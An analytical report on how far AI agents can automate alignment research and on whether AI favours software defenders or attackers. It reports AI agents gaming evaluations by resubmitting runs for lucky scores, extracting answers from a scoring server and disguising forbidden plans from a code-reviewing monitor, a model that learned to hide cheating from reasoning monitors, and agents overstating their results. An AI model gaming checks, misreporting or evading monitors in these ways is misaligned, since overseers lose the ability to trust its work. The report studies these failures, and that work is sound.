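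This calculation may also count the same gain twice. Choosing a good experiment is part of a researcher's job, so some of the 2.3 may already be in the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. If all of it is, safety researchers still need an uplift of 3.7. The example also assumes the same improvement in efficiency for both fields. Jaffe and Sherburn tested AI research tasks where attempts could be ranked against each other, and an AI that plans such experiments well may be worse at planning experiments to find out whether a model is deceiving its developers. The gap would then be wider than the table shows.

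Much of the argument that safety research can keep pace with capability research depends on AI supplying labour while compute stays scarce. That argument fairly clearly weakens as AI gets better at planning experiments, because scarce compute then holds back capability research less.

Some safety researchers may still gain more than the formula implies, because it treats every extra unit of compute alike. If better planning cuts the cost of an experiment from $200,000 to $87,000, an outside group with a total budget of $100,000 can run it for the first time, while a large company would have run it anyway.

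## How far AI can do alignment research

In 2026 Anthropic ran two experiments to find out how much alignment research AI can do. Both used *automated alignment researchers*, AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction. The agents outscored human researchers both times, but the humans had far fewer hours or attempts, and Anthropic chose problems where a computer could score every idea.

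### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, and will then sometimes reward wrong answers without noticing. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for the human and makes some mistakes. They aim to find a training method that makes the strong model much better than the weak one.

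In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The student model had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. It was about eight times the size of its teacher, though both were tiny by current standards. The agents tried to raise a score called *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy with the teacher's labels − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

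Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 64.6% with the teacher's labels has recovered 0.23 of the 20-point gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

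The nine agents had separate workspaces but shared a forum and a store of code. They could train models and send predictions to a server that returned a score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that each agent also got a different, deliberately vague hint about where to start. Without the hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached just under three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also hurt performance, because agents that chose their own steps would try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

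One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, relied on which examples the student treated as similar. If the teacher labelled an example differently from similar examples, the label was probably a mistake. The method ranked examples partly on this basis and trained the student on the higher-ranked half. Wen and colleagues found a few of the agents' ideas alien but could still understand them, and checking the ideas took far less time than inventing them would have.

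The human baseline is weak. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The result is therefore better evidence about cost than about the agents' skill. A company can buy another 800 agent-hours for $18,000, which is much easier than finding more alignment researchers.

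### Results on other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to tasks the agents had not worked on. The better method recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking maths answers and 0.47 in checking code, still twice the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 in maths but made the student worse at checking code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

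The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains Anthropic's commercial models. The result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported this failure in its headline, but the team tried only one idea, once. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, while the full write-up gives its earlier score as 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested this way. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting preferences from the large model was too crude.

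Their less comforting explanation is that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they were given, and a method that depends on such quirks will fail where they are absent. Capability researchers face the same problem when an idea works on a small model but not on a large one, and they discover it when they train the large model. Safety researchers who want to supervise a system smarter than they are may have no correct labels to test their method against.

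### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it chose that answer and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also grouped the programs by the language model that had written them and found that some groups contained more correct programs than others.

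On the main task, agents repeated the same training run with different random seeds and kept the result that happened to score highest. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring server. Each test item had only two possible answers, so an agent could submit its predictions, change one, resubmit, and tell from the change in score which answer was right. Agents did this for the five items they were least sure of.

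Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The 0.97 score may still be a little too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and keep their best result. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

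If agents can produce and test ideas for $22 an hour, alignment researchers will spend more of their time designing tests that an agent can pass only by solving the problem. Wen and colleagues expect test design to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moved from one artificial problem to ten faults that people encounter in real models. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public safety benchmarks. The agent repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

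The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model. The team also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

The "safety gap" on each benchmark is the difference between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that improve all of them. For example, a method that closes 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another has an ordinary average of 41% but a geometric mean of 9%.

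| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
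| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

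More attempts did not make up for a harder problem. The agents closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking after trying 44 methods, but only 26% of the gap on sycophancy after trying 221.

The best methods generalised better than those from April. All ten beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also did better on almost every fault in audits with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so using several benchmarks seems to have mattered.

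Most of the agents' methods were not new. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% were variants of another standard approach. The agents were good at finding a suitable method in the literature and refining it over many rounds. This is valuable in a field short of staff, but finding an approach to an unsolved problem is a different skill.

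### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults, from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours, and the team then implemented and scored the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

But the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents typically got about 150 attempts with feedback after each. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that taking the best of 150 noisy scores exaggerates the agents' result. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the true value.

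The averages overstate the difference between the agents and the humans. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The agents' figure averages the final results of several runs, each of which had already discarded its worse methods, while the human figure averages the proposals of six researchers, good and bad. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

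Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. An experienced researcher's initial idea seems to add little for faults that benchmarks already measure. An agent also costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

Neither experiment measured uplift. Measuring it would require a trial in which alignment researchers work on the same problem with and without agents and can revise their ideas in both cases. Both teams published their code, so outsiders could run such a trial, but no independent replication appears to have come out yet.

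### The test on a commercial model

The April method had failed on a commercial model, so Chen and colleagues tried again with a different task. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker, scoring 156 on Epoch AI's capability index against 158 for Opus 4.8, so the setup resembles the long-term plan of having each generation of AI align a stronger successor.

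Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap across the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This is more impressive than the results on small models, but the test was easier in one important way, because Sonnet 5 worked towards the Petri score itself. In the main experiment, the agents worked towards benchmark scores and Petri served as an independent check. The 65% therefore measures how well Sonnet 5 did on its target, not how well the improvement carries over. Anthropic says the new procedure used data about 15,000 times as efficiently as its normal training, but normal training also has to deal with many problems besides these ten, so the two jobs are of very different size.

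The gains also might not last. Companies train models extensively by rewarding success on coding and other tasks, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improved behaviour would survive such training. If it didn't, someone would have to repeat the work after each round of capability training.

### What changed between the experiments

The August agents had fewer ways to cheat. The April agents submitted predictions, which let them extract answers one at a time. In August, the agents had to submit a trained model and never saw the test items. A monitoring program, also running on Opus 4.8, read each method's code before that code ran. Each agent also had to write its short paper before seeing a result, so it could not invent a justification afterwards.

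A second check after the experiment found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In one transcript, an agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases fit more than one category. None produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as the best.

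Wen and colleagues gave no comparable rate for April, so it is unclear whether cheating became less common. The 2.4% also includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its cheating in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

The August agents also depended on quick experiments. If a team makes 150 attempts at 30 minutes each, with five agents working in parallel, the training takes 15 hours. If each attempt needed a two-day run, the same search would take 60 days and 96 times as much computing time. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and they worry that alignment would then progress more slowly than capability. Shah argued that long tests would hold back capability research more than alignment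 research. That seems right for the faults in the table, but not for faults that appear only in long tasks.

### Whether the score tracks the goal

Chen and colleagues think this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate, because a benchmark shows whether a fix works without the errors of judgement that a human reviewer makes. But someone still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing, because an agent that works hard to raise the score will find any difference between the score and the goal.

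Google has described a case where the two moved in opposite directions. In a small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model came to write about shortcuts less often while taking more of them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
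|---|---|
| Words about cheating in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of cheating in its solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start, 11 of them silently, and the number of cheats grew in line with the signs of cheating. By the end it would have cheated 126 times, 46 of them silently. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest, even though silent cheating had quadrupled.

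In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned cheating about as often throughout. This suggests that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning it. This is a single case, and the run was not used for any commercial model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

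An automated alignment researcher could produce the same effect without intending to. If it tries hundreds of training methods and keeps the one that yields the fewest visible signs of misconduct, it may select a method that teaches the model to hide its misconduct. The monitor in the August experiment would be vulnerable too, because it relied partly on agents admitting in their reasoning that they were cheating.

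Using several benchmarks offers some protection, but safety benchmarks for AI agents often give conflicting results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that different benchmarks produced contradictory rankings of models. It also notes reports from several benchmarks that agents carried out actions they had recognised as unsafe, so a test of a model's safety knowledge may poorly predict its behaviour.

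*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested whether one safety score could substitute for another. The closest match was between two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests, which had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.17 to 0.97. Because both tests measure nearly the same behaviour, even a close match would be little evidence about safety in general.

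### Adding up the evidence

A company that wants to release a model has to combine all its evidence into a judgement of whether the model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-generated research could lead the company to a confident but wrong judgement even if every individual result is correct, because the results may share a flaw.

Suppose a company runs five tests, each of which would miss a deceptive model 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all five miss it because they depend on the same mistaken assumption, such as that the model cannot tell it is being tested, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 20. A sixth test based on the same assumption would barely reduce it.

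Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions because they have the same weights and training data. In August, nearly all of the copies chose the same technique for sycophancy. That did no harm, since a benchmark could show whether the technique worked. It would be much more dangerous if hundreds of agents agreed that a model was safe and nobody could test that conclusion.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train models to produce work that human reviewers approve of, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI can also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals to the model being examined that it is being tested for scheming. These problems arise even without sabotage, but a misaligned model might also do safety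 research badly on purpose.

Human alignment researchers also make errors and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against handing the final judgement to AI, and much weaker against using agents to find better training methods, where a mistake usually means only running another experiment.

### Research without a score

Much alignment research has no benchmark to work towards, so performance on open-ended research also matters. Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which is mostly about trends in AI rather than alignment. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded each result against the requirements they would set for an employee.

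*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result, and the models may have met the easier requirements, so this does not mean that AI could do 65% of the job. The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement.

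GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This mistake would be particularly serious in safety research, because a model being tested for a dangerous ability could look harmless when it had only reached the length limit.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's capability index. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work,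 which is a reason for caution about using AI to review AI research.

However, progress is fast. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate their chart-making.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Anthropic's April announcement suggests that generating many ideas might make up for poor judgement about which are promising. This worked in both experiments because a score identified the best idea, but without a score somebody has to choose which ideas to pursue.

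*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Some models that were among the best at agent tasks did no better than chance, though each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

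A difference of this size can matter when there are many proposals. Suppose a judge compares eight proposals in a three-round knockout, with the same chance of preferring the best one in each round. A judge who is right 77% of the time will pick the best proposal in 46% of cases. A judge who is right 60% of the time will pick it in 22% of cases, and one who guesses will pick it in 12.5%.

The humans in the study were not very reliable either, agreeing only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised the figure by having them discuss their disagreements, and by keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score on which the researchers felt confident. This filtering leaves out the hardest choices. Developers may find it difficult to train AI in this kind of judgement because they have few trustworthy examples for it to learn from.

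### The same test for capability research

AI's poor results on open-ended work put safety at a disadvantage only if AI does better on the capability research that matters. One test suggests that AI struggles with that research too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for improving a trained model, giving each 3,000 hours of chip time. They then compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

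Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for the extra time it took, and the method seemed to come from existing work. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which was the most common form of cheating in Anthropic's August experiment. Their reports made the results look better and more original than they were.

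AI did not match a human invention here, even though the goal was easy to measure. The agents in Anthropic's August experiment did well, but they only needed to adapt a published method. These results are consistent with AI being better at refining known methods than at finding new ones. Safety and capability research both involve both kinds of work, so AI would then give more help to whichever field can make more progress by refinement. That is probably capability research at present, but the ten faults in the August experiment show that safety research also has a good deal of such work.

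The two tests differ too much to compare the fields directly. Anthropic's agents worked with tiny models and made about 150 quick attempts per fault, while Owen and Bye asked for something new that could beat a strong starting point. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose eleven subjects include both alignment and recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI). It has 206 tasks, or about 19 per subject if they are evenly spread. A 50% pass rate on 19 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so only a very large difference between the two subjects would be detectable. The alignment tasks would also have to be about as hard for human experts as the capability tasks, or a difference in scores could reflect the designers' choice of tasks.

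## Whether AI helps those who secure software more than those who attack it

AI should help security engineers a lot, because their results are often easy to check. If an agent reports that a certain input crashes a program, an engineer can run the program on that input to confirm the crash, then run it again after the repair to check the fix.

Attackers can check their results as easily as defenders can. AI could make security engineers ten times as productive and still leave software less safe if it helped attackers even more.

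Developers cannot easily build a model that helps only one side. In October 2026, Anthropic began offering vetted security teams three levels of access to its models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, on 50 simulated security tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for teams approved for defensive work, and none for teams approved to test systems by attacking them. This last group completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. Anthropic had to check who defenders were before giving them the model's full abilities, because the tasks look the same whoever requests them.

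### From finding a flaw to protecting users

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then develop an *exploit*, a way of using the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Defenders have a longer job. After finding a flaw, they have to confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is. The software's maintainers then write and test a repair, called a *patch*, and release a new version. Users stay exposed until they install it.

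AI can speed up both securing and attacking software and still help attackers more. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker and a defender start looking for the same flaw on the same day, and AI makes finding and exploiting flaws ten times as fast.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | | |
| Find the flaw | 100 | 10 |
| Confirm it | 10 | 2 |
| Write and test a patch | 20 | 10 |
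| Release the patch and get users to install it | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 190 | 82 |
| **Attacker** | | |
| Find the flaw | 100 | 10 |
| Develop an exploit | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 20 |

Without AI, users are safe 10 days before the attacker is ready. With AI, the defender finishes in less than half the time, but the attacker is ready 62 days before users are safe. If the defender got the model 62 days earlier, users would be safe by the time the attacker was ready, which is the reasoning behind giving defenders early access.

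How much AI helps each side in practice depends on how much it speeds up each of these steps.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test how much of the defenders' job AI could do without people. Teams built fully autonomous systems to find and patch flaws in real C and Java software, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest. The organisers planted most of the flaws, so they knew what there was to find.

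In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, about four-fifths, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA reports that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, which lowers the rates for the final to 77% and 61%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

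The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11 of these, all in Java programs, but for none of the six in C. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to search important open-source software. By March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

This is good evidence that AI can speed up finding flaws and writing patches, and the 2025 systems used much weaker models than today's. But for the planted flaws, the defenders' job ended with the patch. No maintainer had to decide whether it suited the project, and no users had to install it.

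### Exploiting flaws and finding them

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached one conclusion about the model's ability to find flaws and a different one about its ability to exploit them.

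Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Only one of the benchmarks was explicitly about defence, so the clearest improvement was in a skill that attackers need.

Defenders can use a model's ability to write exploits too. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so maintainers waste less time on false alarms. Epoch AI considers this one of Mythos Preview's main advantages for finding flaws.

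It was less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free AI use, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for such a large search. Epoch AI had no benchmark that could settle the matter, because models already scored close to the maximum on those that tested finding flaws in source code.

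Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already scanned the code with several other AI tools.

If money explains most of the surge, attackers with enough money could already have found many of these flaws using older models. In that case, Glasswing made the world safer by paying defenders to look first, but only to the extent that somebody repaired the flaws they found.

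### More reports than repairs

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that progress in software security now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. The Hacker News reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, but there appears to be no public count of how many they repaired.

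The figures are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the early counts of reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
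| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a patch nearly tripled. Over these five months, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched about 3. The true gap was probably smaller, because maintainers do not always announce patches and Anthropic can count only those it knows about. Many of the reports were also recent.

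Suspected flaws also have to wait for review before they are reported. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check them, and by November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966. They judged 94% of these to be real, so Claude is rarely wrong when it identifies a flaw. But people still have to reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report.

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because this figure leaves out flaws that are still unpatched, and maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Even two weeks is about 450 times the 45 minutes that a patch took in DARPA's contest. Most of the delay must come from something other than writing the patch, such as reading the report, testing the change and finding time for unpaid work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic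 to send reports more slowly.

Companies that repair their own code fix flaws faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, and the total covers many companies. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who does the work. A company can tell its staff to install a fix, while an open-source project usually depends on volunteers.

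Anthropic has also tried to help with repairs. In August it set aside $35 million in free use of Claude for organisations that help open-source maintainers, SecurityWeek reports. This will help most if AI can take over sorting reports and writing patches, because it does not give volunteers more time to do this work themselves.

### Disputes over the Glasswing figures

Some security experts distrust Anthropic's account. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding the details. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck found only 217 repairs marked in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic publishes the full details of a flaw only when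 its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference.

VulnCheck also noticed that the ledger listed 2 duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as flaws that Claude itself had reported twice, so they show that Anthropic sent maintainers needless work. VulnCheck took the increase as a sign that other people were finding and fixing flaws still in the queue, but the duplicates don't show that anyone else had found them.

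VulnCheck's other main criticism concerns how dangerous the flaws are. It linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. This suggests that most flaws AI finds are of little use to attackers. However, Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can patch them before attackers learn of them, and this process would also keep the number low if it worked. The count also excludes any flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

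### What 45 reports did for curl

Because human review is slow, in October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed AI reports to the maintainers of projects that request it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed by reports and recommends the service only to those that can keep up.

The curl project signed up, and on 5 November it received 45 reports of security flaws in one email. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, spread the reports over several days to spare his team (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

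| The maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The curl maintainers counted only 11% of Claude's 45 reports as security flaws by the project's standards, which it had recently raised. This figure isn't comparable to the 94% that the security firms confirmed, because the firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainers would never bother to fix it. Claude was bad at judging which faults mattered but good at finding them, since the maintainers found that 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, described a real problem of some kind.

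The reports were also too long, and most concerned problems no user had run into. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the report and write the fix. In the one report that was completely wrong, the suggested patch would have created the flaw the report described. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs had still not been dealt with. Stenberg wrote that the project might leave the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

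Trivial findings are, however, encouraging for defenders. Curl's maintainers have looked for flaws for years, with many tools, and one of the strongest scanners available now finds only minor ones. An attacker with the same model would presumably find little more. If most of the serious flaws in a program can be found and fixed, a thorough search helps defenders more than attackers, because a patch permanently stops an exploit from working for users who install it. Few projects have had as much attention as curl, though, and new code brings new flaws.

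### Proofs instead of searches

Defenders can also use AI to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, which is called *formal verification*. A proof covers every possible input, while a test shows only that the program works on the inputs someone tried. Testers can't try every possible file or message, because even a four-byte input has about 4.3 billion possible values.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

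The team started with the libraries' existing "fuzz tests", which feed a library large amounts of semi-random data to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains how the team automatically turned each test into a precise claim that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. Claude then tried to prove each claim. When a bug made a claim false, Claude had to fix the bug first, and it prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

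The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them, because a computer checks them, as it does AI's proofs in mathematics. In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) had argued ten months earlier that this checking makes AI well suited to the work, because a model's mistakes then waste only time.

Attackers have little use for proofs that software is free of certain flaws. Getting better at finding bugs helps both sides, but once a library is proven unable to crash, a better model will not find a way to crash it. This makes formal verification the strongest reason to expect AI to favour defence in the long run.

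### What the proofs leave open

The comparison with seL4 is too favorable to Claude, because the seL4 proof establishes that the system does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs rule out only crashes, memory errors and similar failures. Proving that a program never crashes does not rule out flaws like the one Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. That flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website.

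OpenNET reports that Claude has also proved a stronger kind of claim, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, matches the published standard. Such a proof requires an existing written definition of correct behaviour, which is much easier to produce for a compression method than for a whole banking system, and far easier than for an honest AI model.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs also cover only 239 particular test programs and assume a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V chip. Other ways of using the same libraries may still be unsafe. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reports a complete proof for one x86 program. Zellic and V12 believe the proof is the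 first of its kind, and they relied on expert guidance as well as AI to produce it.

Proofs about code do not protect a company whose employee gives away a password. They also do not remove the slowest step in the defenders' job, which is getting users of a library to install the repaired version, and those users are no safer until they do.

### Flaws in AI-written code

AI also increases the amount of code that needs protection. The Hacker News quotes a figure, apparently from the security company Veracode, that AI introduced a security risk in about 44% of coding tasks. Without a comparable figure for human programmers, this does not show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Companies still need to check AI-written code, including patches, which can introduce new flaws.

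The quantity of AI code would be a problem even if it were as safe as human code. Suppose a company's programmers used to create 100 flaws a month, and reviewers and testing tools caught 60 before release, leaving 40 for attackers to find.

| Code written | Flaws created | Share to catch so that only 40 escape |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 60% |
| Twice as much | 200 | 80% |
| Eight times as much | 800 | 95% |

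The twofold and eightfold increases roughly match the rises in output per engineer at the software firm that ordered a doubling and at Anthropic, respectively. The security team at such a company may gain a great deal from AI and still fall behind, because the same tools let everyone else produce more for it to check.

Writing and scanning code with the same generation of models could eventually reverse this. Anthropic expects developers to use models like Mythos to catch flaws before release, when fixing them takes little work and users don't have to install a patch. It regards the present, when people find flaws faster than they patch them, as a dangerous interim period.

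### AI companies' own systems

AI companies are better placed than most to benefit from AI in defence. They own much of the code they run, get the strongest models first, and can repair their servers without waiting for users to install an update. In the invented example above, a company that could install a patch in one day instead of 60 would finish in 23 days, only three days after the attacker. Anthropic describes Claude as extremely effective at securing its own systems, but published no figures with the claim.

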